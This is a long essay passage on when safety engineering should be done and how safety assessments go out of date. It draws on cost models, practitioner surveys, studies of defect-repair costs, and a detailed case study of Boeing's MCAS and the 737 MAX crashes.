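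The assessments cost F/T a month. Changes arrive steadily, so on average rT/2 of them are waiting, at a cost of hrT/2 a month. The total monthly cost is

C(T) = F/T + hrT/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives −F/T² + hr/2 = 0, so the total is lowest when T = √(2F/(hr)). Companies have used the same formula for more than a century to decide how much stock to order at a time.

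With ten changes a month and a waiting cost of $1,000 per change per month, the results are:

| Cost of one assessment | Cheapest interval | Changes in each batch | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 6.3 months | 63 | about $63,000 |
| $20,000 | 2 months | 20 | $20,000 |
| $2,000 | 0.63 months, or 19 days | 6 | about $6,300 |

If each assessment costs $200,000, a developer that saves up six months of changes is acting rationally, at least when only its own costs are counted. Monthly assessments would cost it $205,000 a month, more than three times the minimum monthly cost. The cheapest interval between assessments depends on the square root of the cost of an assessment, so cutting that cost a hundredfold would make the interval only ten times shorter. Language models might make some of the analysis cheaper, but a modest saving would barely change the schedule.

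Developers might wait too long between assessments because the delay adds little to their costs. In the model, annual assessments cost about $77,000 a month, only 21% more than the cheapest schedule, so a manager who doubles the interval to protect a launch date would hardly notice the difference in the accounts.

However, the model includes only the developer's costs. Suppose the waiting changes include safety fixes, and each month of delay to an average change causes $3,000 of harm to patients on top of the developer's $1,000 cost. The best interval for the developer and patients combined would be √(400,000/40,000), or about 3.2 months, half what the developer would choose. Compensation claims and recalls would shift some of the cost of this harm to the developer, but usually late and only in part.

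The fixed fee for each assessment is another simplification. Adding a cost proportional to the number of changes would not affect the best interval, since the total would be the same on every schedule. But if changes interact, a batch of 63 could take far more than ten times as long to assess as a batch of 6, which would favour shorter intervals. The model also ignores the possibility that a mistake becomes more expensive to repair the longer it remains.

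More importantly, the model explains why outside assessments are rare, but not why hazard analysis starts late. The pump's engineers don't need to pay an assessor to ask how high a nurse might hang the pump. Their hazard analysis becomes as infrequent as the assessments only if they treat it as preparation for an assessment, which is the check-the-box approach.

### Is cost really the reason?

Most of these causes come down to money or time, so it is tempting to conclude that developers do safety work late because it is cheaper. Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey supports this only in part. They advertised an online questionnaire through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and similar channels between July and September 2017, and 124 safety practitioners answered at least some of it. The main results on cost and time were:

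| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How often do economic factors strongly influence the handling of hazards? | Often 36, rarely or occasionally 48, never 9, don't know 6 |
| How much do budget cuts harm safety activities? | High impact 37, medium 39, low 12, none 5, don't know 5 |
| How much does schedule pressure harm them? | High impact 43, medium 31, low 12, none 4, don't know 5 |
| How much do postponed safety decisions harm them? | High impact 46, medium 36, low 5, none 2, don't know 6 |
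| How do people in your field view safety? (95 respondents, who could choose several answers) | A necessity independent of cost 50, a cost factor 30, a tedious mandated task 30, a beneficial factor 27, a secondary issue 21 |

Gleirscher and Nyokabi concluded that their data lack evidence that safety is typically a cost-benefit question, but this conclusion depends on the thresholds they chose. To accept that people in many fields see safety mainly as a cost, they required more than 60% of respondents to choose "a cost factor", and 32% did. To accept that a lack of resources hinders safety work, they required a median answer that economic factors "often" have a strong influence, and the median was "rarely or occasionally".

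But more than a third answered "often", and only nine people answered "never". In the revised version of the paper, *System Safety Practice*, Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2019) use the same responses and write in the abstract that safety is "occasionally a cost-benefit question", which describes the answers better. The high scores for budget cuts and schedule pressure do not contradict this, because respondents rated how much harm these do, not how often they happen.

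The survey is also a weak test of why safety work is late, because its questions covered how hazards are handled but not when the work is done. A company can consider safety necessary at any price and still prefer to pay for it once. Most respondents also worked in safety or engineering roles, so they may have seen the late inputs and rushed reviews but not the budget decisions behind them.

The sample also has limits. Respondents volunteered, response rates ranged from 0.1% to 5% across channels, and more than half of the answers came from Germany, Britain and the United States. Gleirscher and Nyokabi estimate that there are 100 to 1,000 times as many safety practitioners as they reached, and accept that they cannot draw confident general conclusions. People who join safety forums may care more about safety than their colleagues do, or have more complaints about it, so it is hard to say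 which way the results are biased.

More recent interviews about software security, where specialists face similar problems, also suggest causes other than a lack of money and staff. In *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), a study of the German software industry, participants mentioned problems of process and organisation 34 times and complexity 32 times, but a lack of knowledge and personnel only five times. The number of mentions doesn't measure how serious a problem is, and findings about security may not apply to safety. Still, if safety teams are similar, hiring more specialists would achieve little unless companies also involved them earlier.

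The written comments in Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey support this view. One practitioner said that being excluded from the requirements stage made safety more expensive and turned the job into "a late check in the box". Another had worked at two places where safety was "a check box activity at best", and at others where it began before the design and cost less. These are individual opinions, but they suggest that some companies do safety work late even when this saves no money. An aerospace engineer, by contrast, said that safety in their work is part of systems engineering from the start and "does not get left out".

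## Whether early safety decisions matter more and late fixes cost more

The practitioners who complained that projects involved them too late believed that this made products both more dangerous and more expensive. The usual argument for this belief has four steps:

1. Early decisions determine most of a product's hazards.
2. The best way to deal with a hazard is to choose a design that doesn't have it.
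3. Changing the design becomes very expensive once it is settled.
4. A developer who looks for hazards late therefore has to make do with warnings and procedures.

Leveson (2013) argues in *An Introduction to System Safety* that whether a developer can afford to eliminate a hazard, or only to control it, depends on how far development has gone when someone identifies it. In her view, adding protective equipment to a finished design usually costs more and works less well. The evidence for the individual steps in this argument varies a lot in quality.

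### The order of precedence for controls

American defence policy has long preferred removing hazards by design. In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least effective. According to AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*, engineers should first try to select a design or material that removes the hazard, and if they can't, change the design to reduce the risk. The next options are safety devices, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. An earlier edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, used a similar order, from "design for minimum risk" through safety devices and warning devices to procedures and training.

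The controls near the bottom depend on more things going right. A safety device protects the patient only if its sensor, software and mechanism all work. An alarm also needs a nurse close enough to hear it, and an instruction needs every nurse to remember it on every shift. If a hospital hangs its pumps 10,000 times a year and the staff follow an instruction about height 99% of the time, they will hang a pump too high 100 times.

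The invented infusion pump has a valve that can stick open. If this happens while the pump hangs well above the patient, gravity increases the flow. The later the makers discover this problem, the fewer options they have. The table compares their options at three different times.

| Control, in order of preference | At concept | At prototype | In production, with 10,000 pumps in hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
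| Select another design: rollers that always pinch the tube shut, so there is no valve to stick | Change a sketch | Design a new mechanism and housing, and repeat most tests | Replace the product |
| Alter the design: a spring that closes the valve if the power fails or the controller loses track of it | Add it to the drawings | Add it if the housing has room, and repeat the valve tests | Recall every pump |
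| Add a safety device: faster detection and automatic shut-off | Specify it | Change the software, and perhaps the sensor | Update the software, if the existing sensor is fast enough |
| Add a warning: an alarm for excess flow | Specify it | Change the software | Update the software |
| Rely on procedures: tell nurses to keep the pump level with the patient | Write the instruction | Write the instruction | Send a notice to every hospital |

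All five controls remain possible. The makers could still recall all 10,000 pumps, but the better controls now cost so much more that they will be tempted to send the notice instead. Under the standard, developers who cannot eliminate a risk need only reduce it as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, so a developer who finds the hazard late can truthfully say that a better control is no longer affordable.

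The table also shows that the last step of the argument is too strong. The makers can still improve the automatic shut-off after the pumps are in hospitals, because that control is mostly software. A late analysis leaves only warnings and procedures when all the better controls need new hardware or the existing hardware has no spare capacity.

Engineers who follow the ranking must still analyse the control they choose. Using rollers instead of a valve removes the risk of a stuck valve, but a motor that runs too fast would still deliver too much drug. A valve that closes when the power fails protects against an overdose, but it could kill a patient who needs a continuous supply of a drug to maintain blood pressure. These risks are reasons to compare designs while several are still available.

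### How much early decisions settle

According to Leveson, engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related design decisions during concept development, requirements definition and architectural design. Safety engineers often repeat the figure and usually credit it to a 1984 report by Frola and Miller on safety in aircraft programmes. In her article, Leveson cites no source for the figure and does not explain how the decisions were counted.

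The figure of 70 to 90 percent is hard to interpret without a method of counting decisions. Choosing between a valve and rollers is one decision, and so is choosing the volume of an alarm, but they do not affect safety equally. People sometimes shorten the claim to say that engineers make most safety decisions in the concept stage, but Leveson's version also includes requirements and architecture, which can take up a large part of a project. The figure is best treated as an experienced engineer's estimate.

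Leveson's history of the field gives a more concrete reason to look at the whole system early. In the 1950s, each engineer on the American Atlas and Titan missiles was responsible for the reliability of his own component, and many problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed until it was too late. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of entering service. But investigators traced the early losses to flaws in operations and management as well as design, so the history does not show how much of the danger came from early choices.

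Tan, Otto and Wood (2017) provide better numbers in *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, which examined two drone programmes at one aerospace company over seven years. They found 58 cases in which a design missed one of its 211 system-level requirements. They then used design reports, change requests, failure reports and interviews with the engineers to find the activity in which each mistake began.

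| Stage | Mistakes that began here | Mistakes discovered here |
|---|---|---|
| Before the company froze the concept | 32 | 8 |
| Between concept freeze and design freeze | 25 | 7 |
| After design freeze, including testing | 1 | 19 |
| In service | 0 | 24 |

All but one of the 58 mistakes began before design freeze, but the company discovered 43 of them (74%) after it. Requirements analysis alone produced 23. Tan and colleagues had two engineers repeat the classification, and their agreement was good, so the pattern is unlikely to reflect just one person's judgement about where each mistake began.

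Tan and colleagues also calculated that decisions before design freeze accounted for 86% of the expected cost of a programme, and presented this as support for an old rule of thumb that 80% of cost depends on design. But the 86% includes the cost of doing the work in the first place, and 92 of the 135 development activities, or 68%, took place before design freeze. Decisions before design freeze would therefore have accounted for 68% of the cost even in a programme with no mistakes.

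The concept stage contained 17 of the 135 activities, or 13%, yet Tan and colleagues' figures imply that it was responsible for about 43% of the expected rework. Ten of those 17 activities produced at least one mistake, compared with 21 of the 75 between concept freeze and design freeze. The numbers are small and come from one company. Most of the mistakes concerned performance, such as range or an overheating electronics module, and did not necessarily involve hazards. The figures still support the idea that early decisions have unusually large consequences.

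But they also show that early decisions are unusually likely to be wrong, which complicates the case for early analysis. *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* (van Gelder, Klaassen and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem as the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn more about a technology's risks as it develops but become less able to control them. Thirteen of the drones' missed requirements were found only in the final flight tests, and another 24 only in service. A more careful team probably would not have found all of them on paper.

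Better methods might find more of them. Fleming and Leveson (2018), in *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development*, argue that the main barrier to designing safety in from the start is that existing analysis tools work poorly at the concept stage. They were introducing a new technique to fill this gap, so they had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Their claim is still plausible for an FMEA, which needs a list of components that may not exist at that stage.

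### What a late repair costs

The best-known evidence about delay comes from Barry Boehm, an American software engineer who published it in 1976 and expanded it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. He found that the cost of correcting a mistake rises steeply with each phase of development. In larger projects the cost grew about a hundredfold before delivery, while in small projects it grew much less. McConnell, in *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs*, cites later work by Boehm and Philip Papaccio for an increase of 50 to 200 times.

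*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) investigates where such numbers come from. Boehm used data from large systems at IBM, the telephone companies GTE and Bell Labs, and the defence contractor TRW. The companies' individual data points are not available, and it is unclear whether two of the four sources measured hours of work or money. Nearly every later citation that Menzies and colleagues followed led back to Boehm's book or related work. The many textbooks that repeat the curve therefore add little to the evidence for it.

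Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) extended the claim to hardware in a NASA study, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, which considered systems like a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. They calculated costs in three ways: by adding up the costs of individual repair tasks, by breaking down total project costs, and by using a hypothetical project. They estimated that a requirements mistake that costs one unit to correct immediately would cost 21 to 78 units to correct during integration and testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 in operation.

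The range for operation is too wide to be much use for planning. Menzies and colleagues also criticised a table in the NASA paper that lists nine sets of multipliers from earlier "studies". Four were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and only Boehm's used real project data. This weakens the paper's survey of earlier work more than its own estimates, which Menzies and colleagues count among the few sources based on real projects.

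Peter Feiler and other engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have published similar estimates for aircraft software. They estimate that developers introduce about 70% of faults during requirements and architecture work, and find about 80% only in integration testing or later, when repair costs many times more. They took the figures from earlier publications, including Boehm's book, so their estimates don't independently test his curve. The drone data show a similar delay between when engineers make mistakes and when they find them.

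Menzies and colleagues then ran their own test, which they believe is the largest so far. They used records from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014, including banking systems, consumer applications, engineering tools and 15 medical device projects. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method from the Software Engineering Institute in which developers log their working time by the minute. Developers also recorded the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. Menzies and colleagues divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed, then compared the results across phases.

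The study found no consistent effect of delay on how long mistakes took to resolve. The median requirements mistake took 13 minutes to resolve in a requirements review, 10 minutes in unit testing, 33 minutes in integration testing and 24 minutes in system testing, but these differences were not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for mistakes from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing.

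Each figure in the table is the cost of correcting a mistake from the requirements or concept stage, as a multiple of the cost of correcting it straight away. The Boehm figures are those quoted by Menzies and colleagues.

| Source | Found in design | Found in coding or building | Found in testing | Found in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm, large software systems | 5 | 10 | 50 | not given |
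| Stecklein and colleagues, spacecraft and military aircraft | 3–8 | 7–16 | 21–78 | 29 to more than 1,500 |
| Tan and colleagues, drones | 2.9 | not given | 15.1 | 13.0 |
| Menzies and colleagues, mostly small software projects | 0.7–0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8–2.5 | not measured |

### Why the results differ

The projects differed greatly in how much other work depended on the mistake. Half of the projects in the 2016 study lasted 61 days or less, and the median team had six people. A team that discovers a misunderstood requirement after a month has not built much on it. On a drone programme, engineers may have sized the wings, engine and battery for a wrong weight estimate, and correcting the estimate means resizing all three. Tan and colleagues measured this chain of repeated activities, whereas Menzies and colleagues measured minutes per defect. About a quarter of the defects in the Menzies study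 were in comments and other documentation.

This fits what Menzies and colleagues suggest about large systems. The effect may still hold, they write, for a system's basic architecture, such as the design of an aircraft carrier, while teams working on smaller parts, such as radar displays, can change their minds more cheaply. They say they have no evidence either way about high-assurance software or architecturally complex systems. When they divided their data into smaller groups, the groups were too small to reveal an effect, so the 15 medical device projects don't show whether it holds for medical devices.

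Fixing hardware involves costs that fixing software often avoids. To correct a design defect, a developer who has already made tooling and sold thousands of units has to change the tooling and repair every unit. Tan and colleagues cite a report from Ricoh, which makes copiers, that correcting a design defect cost $35 during design and $690,000 in field service. The second figure is nearly 20,000 times the first, mostly because the same mistake had to be corrected in many machines. If replacing the valve in the hypothetical pump costs $150, a mistake that an engineer could correct on a drawing in an afternoon costs $1.5 million to correct in 10,000 pumps. A software update could reach the same pumps far more cheaply, although the makers may need to have the updated software assessed again.

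Menzies and colleagues reported medians and 90th percentiles, which describe ordinary faults well but can miss a rare one that takes far longer to fix. Suppose testers find 1,000 faults. They correct 999 of them in 12 minutes each, about 200 hours in total, but the last requires a new valve and 2,000 hours of work. That one fault accounts for 91% of the time, yet the median and the 90th percentile are both 12 minutes. Menzies and colleagues reply that common outliers would appear in the upper percentiles. This is true, but safety engineers worry about outliers too rare to appear there.

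A simple comparison of early and late repairs can also be biased in the other direction, overstating the cost of delay. The mistakes that survive until testing may be the hardest to find and understand, in which case they would have been expensive to correct at any time. Tan and colleagues partly avoided this bias by comparing the work each mistake required with the work it would have required if engineers had caught it immediately. But they had to derive the second figure from the company's standard procedures, because nobody can observe it.

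A flat cost curve can result from good early work. All 171 teams in the 2016 study by Menzies and colleagues used a method that emphasises reviews, and they removed 44% of their defects before coding. The study also describes a missile defence system with a million lines of safety-critical software, where the cost of changes rose only slowly during coding and testing. Boehm attributed this to a process that focused on removing architectural risks early. It would be a mistake to cancel that early work because the curve is flat. The study had no comparison group without the method, so it cannot show how much the method contributed. Two of its four authors worked for the institute that developed the method, though they disclosed this and claimed no credit for the method.

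### How large the multiplier needs to be

Starting safety work early can save time even if late fixes take far less than 100 times as long as early ones. In the earlier example of the pump's hazard analysis, starting early added 72 hours of updates over a year if the team knew what each design change affected. Suppose the early start catches three mistakes that testers would otherwise have found, and each takes 20 hours to correct early. If correcting them late takes m times as long, the early start saves 60 × (m − 1) hours of repairs, which equals the 72 added hours when m is 2.2.

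The drone programmes' multiplier of 15 for mistakes found in testing is far above that break-even level, while most of the ratios from the 171 software projects are below it. But if the team has poor records and must redo the whole analysis after every change, the early start adds 1,440 hours and the break-even multiplier rises to 25. Early work would then lose money even at the drone company. The economic argument can therefore depend as much on the cost of updating the analysis as on the cost of late repairs.

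This calculation leaves out the benefit to patients. The most relevant evidence here is the drone study's odd finding that mistakes from the concept stage cost slightly less to deal with in service than in testing, at 13 times the immediate cost instead of 15. Tan and colleagues explain that instead of repairing the mistakes it found in service, the company usually revised the requirement, accepted that the aircraft did not comply with the original one, and changed how people operated it.

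The last step of the argument predicts this. It also means that repair costs can understate the harm of delay, because a developer who gives up on a repair spends very little. The preference for removing hazards by design is therefore well founded, and so is the claim that physical products and basic architecture become expensive to change. It is plausible that early choices determine most hazards, but there is no trustworthy figure for the percentage. Software repair costs do not always rise steeply.

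All of this supports starting hazard analysis at the concept stage, but not ending it there, since the drone company learned of 24 of its 58 mistakes only once the aircraft were in service.

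## Why a one-time assessment goes out of date

The drone company would have had to correct its early analysis after what it learned in service, even if it had never changed the design. Most products also change, which gives a second argument for continuous safety work that holds whether or not late repairs are expensive. An assessment describes one version of a system in one setting, so an assessment that was correct when the regulator accepted it can be wrong a year later.

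In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid observe that developers normally write the first safety case before the system has operated, so they have to predict how the equipment and its operators will behave. Kelly and McDermid think this alone makes later revision almost inevitable.

### What can change

The table shows four kinds of change to the hypothetical infusion pump, whose makers claim that a stuck valve gives the patient no more than 2 ml of unwanted drug.

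| Kind of change | Invented pump | Effect on the old assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The makers switch to a cheaper valve that can let through 650 ml an hour instead of 500 | About 1.8 ml flows before detection, so the shut-off mechanism has 1.1 seconds to act instead of 4.4 |
| Use | Nurses start using the pump for newborn babies | The 2 ml claim is still true, but 2 ml may now be a dangerous dose |
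| Knowledge of a hazard | Hospitals report that a cleaning fluid makes the valve stick once in 1,000 hours, not once in 10,000 | The fault tree's estimate of one overdose in ten million hours becomes one in a million |
| A machine-learning component | The makers retrain the software that recognises a blocked tube | The old test results describe software that is no longer in the pump |

Changes in use are easy to miss because nobody submits a change request for them. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British trains. The safety case relies on drivers responding to the buzzer, but a driver who hears it too often may learn to cancel it without thinking. The argument for the equipment's safety then no longer holds, even though the equipment hasn't changed.

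Machine-learning components learn their behaviour from data, and retraining one changes many of its internal settings at once. Engineers therefore cannot see what is different by reading a few altered lines. Suppose the pump's original software detects 95% of blocked tubes in both adults and children, while the retrained version detects 98% in adults but only 80% in children. If 90% of patients are adults, overall detection rises from 95% to 96.2%, even though the software misses four times as many blockages in children. Even if a regulator approved the retraining in advance, the makers still need to test for this kind of decline.

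An assessment can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. If a hospital switches to softer tubing, the pressure signals may no longer resemble the data the software learned from, and its detection rate could fall.

### How Boeing's MCAS changed

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a design changes and its safety assessment isn't updated. Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on about 600,000 pages of records. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examines how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the flight controls. The review's specialists came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

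The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), these changes led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. This software could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, as measured by only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

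Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser further. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in each activation had risen from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, out of a physical maximum of just under 5 degrees nose-down.

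This made an old assumption much more important. Boeing had assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives the speed of the movement as 0.27 degrees a second. If both versions moved at that speed, the results would be:

| | Limit of 0.6 degrees | Limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the limit | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
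| Movement if the pilot responds after 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| Movement if the pilot responds after 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Under the old limit, MCAS would have stopped before even a fast pilot responded, so a slow response made no difference to a single activation. Under the new limit, a slow response more than doubled the stabilizer movement compared with a fast one. This comparison overstates the change because a given movement has less effect at low speed, but it also understates it because MCAS could activate again after the pilot had corrected the first movement.

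The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The review team found no studies to support it. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as "catastrophic".

### Which assessments Boeing revised, and what the FAA knew

After the redesign, Boeing did not re-evaluate MCAS or analyse the effects of single and multiple failures, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review made the slightly milder finding that Boeing had not "consistently updated" the functional hazard assessment and the system safety assessment. Boeing had also not adequately reviewed its design assumptions or identified how the changes might add to the crew's workload.

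One calculation in the safety assessment depended heavily on when a failure would occur. Boeing classed one MCAS failure as "hazardous", a grade below catastrophic, so it had to show that the failure's probability was no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly. The failure itself could then be as likely as one in 10,000 and still meet that limit. The review team said this multiplication was not standard practice. In both of the later crashes, a false sensor reading activated MCAS within minutes of an ordinary take-off.

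The FAA knew that MCAS existed but had little chance to understand it. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". In 2016, hours after Boeing managers approved the redesign of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

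Boeing never gave the FAA the result of the ten-second simulator test, and the committee accepts that no rule required it to. The review team found that Boeing had given separate groups within the FAA only fragments of its information about MCAS. The team believes that specialists with the full details would probably have demanded further analysis.

### Cost, training and the two crashes

Boeing was competing with Airbus's A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million an aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. MCAS threatened Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training because a new flight-control function might justify more training.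 Boeing's managers also rejected an engineer's proposal for an additional airspeed indicator, partly because it might have led to simulator training.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the crashes using the reports of the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigators. On 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On its next flight, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the flight deck told the crew how to switch off the power to the stabiliser, which allowed them to land safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had switched off the power.

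The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise it. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency directive that added instructions for pilots to the flight manual. The directive left MCAS unchanged and relied on procedures, which the American military ranks as the weakest kind of control. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

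Other people's mistakes contributed, including the faulty repair of the Lion Air sensor and the incomplete log entry. But safety assessments for airliners have to allow for a failed sensor and a confused crew. The FAA (2022) reviewed the aircraft and listed three safety issues with MCAS: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how much control it had over the stabiliser. Boeing's corrected version compares the readings from both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

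### What Congress and the FAA changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Congress directed the FAA to require a system safety assessment of every significant change a manufacturer makes when it derives an airliner from an existing model. The manufacturer must update the assessment for each significant change after that. Each assessment must consider the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times, and the manufacturer must give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment.

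These provisions closely match what went wrong with MCAS, but the Act leaves the FAA to decide which changes are significant, and the FAA depends on the developer to describe them accurately. A separate provision helps by requiring developers to disclose systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

In August 2024, the FAA issued a rule that revised its requirements for system safety assessments. The revision was based on recommendations an advisory group had made in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to speed it up. Under the rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. This would not necessarily have stopped MCAS from relying on one sensor, because Boeing had classed the failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic. The rule protects passengers only if the classification is correct and remains correct as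 the design changes.

Rules of this kind normally govern new applications, and a major certification programme can take five years. Nearly all airliners in service in late 2026 were therefore certified under older requirements.

### Early work that did not follow the design

Boeing did safety work during development, which complicates the case against the check-the-box approach. Its test pilot encountered the problem with MCAS more than four years before the FAA certified the aircraft. Engineers wrote hazard assessments during development and kept revising the internal documents that set out the requirements for MCAS. Between 2015 and 2018, they included the ten-second result in at least six of those documents, including one dated 30 March 2016, the day Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual.

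Boeing failed to update its earlier safety work to account for the redesign. The manager who served as the programme's chief engineer told the committee's staff that, when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds. Other people at Boeing knew each of these facts. In December 2015, an engineer authorised to act on the FAA's behalf had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure.

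Even if a team starts early and updates its documents often, someone still has to check which earlier conclusions depended on the old design each time the design changes. That person needs access to the information to do this and the authority to stop the change.

The two investigations emphasize different reasons why this didn't happen. The committee stresses commercial pressure and concealment, while the review team stresses fragmented documents and a certification process with too little feedback when designs changed. Both accounts are plausible, but they call for different remedies. Better records would have helped a manager who wanted to know how MCAS could fail, but would have made much less difference if the manager preferred not to know.

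### Why the effects of a change are hard to trace

In a change impact analysis, the engineer starts with the altered part, follows the recorded links to everything that depends on it, and decides whether each earlier conclusion still holds.

The 737 MAX shows how reassessing only a change and the areas it affects can miss something important, even when engineers follow the rules. The FAA's rule for changed products required Boeing to assess both. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and adding MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the assessment. But MCAS used their readings, so a false reading could now move the stabiliser, which it could not do before. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also require developers to examine the areas that affect a change.

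Practitioners have another difficulty besides too much information and poor tools. According to Gleirscher and Nyokabi, the 14 people whom Borg and others interviewed struggled to understand why they were doing change impact analysis. Engineers who see no purpose in the analysis may well treat it as another form to complete. The respondents to de la Vara and others' survey needed better tools, but better tools would not give engineers a reason to care about the result. Fourteen interviews are too few to establish how common this problem is.

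Kelly and McDermid developed a method for tracing the effects of a change through a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, partly from discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. The engineer marks the requirement, evidence or condition that the change puts in doubt, then follows the links to every claim that might be affected. A doubtful test result can undermine the claims above it, while a doubtful operating condition can undermine the claim it is attached to and all the claims below that one, because they inherit the condition.

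By design, the method marks more claims than the change affects. An engineer then checks whether the change affects each marked claim and repairs the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for every decision that a change has no effect, because a later reader could not otherwise tell whether the engineer had considered the effect or overlooked it.

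One example is the control system of a nuclear reactor, which must respond to a dangerous condition in less than five seconds. The evidence that it does is a calculation that the slowest response takes 2.7 seconds, and tests in which the slowest took 2.4. Engineers then discover a flaw in the software that did the calculation. The 2.7-second figure is now in doubt, and the five-second claim may be too. The tests still support that claim with 2.6 seconds to spare, so the operator has time to repeat the calculation. If the new answer is 2.9 seconds, the engineers correct that figure and the five-second claim still holds.

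The reactor's safety case can tolerate the error because it has a wide margin and two independent kinds of evidence. The hypothetical pump's safety case has neither, so a modest increase in flow casts doubt on its main claim. Developers who expect frequent changes therefore have a reason to build larger margins into their designs, even if the first version doesn't need them.

Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that the method works only if the diagram matches the full safety case, and that it leaves out some links, such as those between an FMEA and a fault tree that uses its failure rates. They also consider software support essential for all but trivial examples, and parts of the tracing can now be automated. Their paper demonstrates the method on examples but does not measure how many of the affected claims it helps engineers find.

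The method would have worked for MCAS only if somebody had recorded the original limit and the four-second response as conditions of the safety argument. The redesign would then have cast doubt on every claim that depended on them. Even then, an engineer could have marked those claims as unaffected. After a test flight in June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Something close to that later happened on both flights that crashed.

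### How small errors accumulate

Even a team that is usually right will eventually misjudge a change. Suppose it makes 40 changes that it considers harmless, and each has an independent 2% chance of being harmful. The chance that all 40 are harmless is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one error is about 55%.

| Changes judged harmless | At least one error, if 2% of judgements are wrong | At least one error, if 0.5% are wrong |
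|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 40 | 55% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |

To keep the chance of any error in 40 changes below 5%, the team would have to be wrong in fewer than about one in 780 judgements (0.13%). Few teams could show that their error rate is this low, because they would need to check thousands of past decisions.

The 2% figure is only an illustration, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. A team that wrongly believes a sensor doesn't matter will probably make the same mistake about every change that involves the sensor. For the same average error rate, this kind of repetition makes a record with no errors more likely, but the errors that do occur come in groups. Not every error causes an accident, since many would surface in testing or turn out to matter little.

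The calculation also leaves out changes that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Forty changes form 780 pairs, far more than anyone would examine one by one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found a similar weakness in the FAA's rule for changed products, which handled individual changes well but not their cumulative effects. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967.

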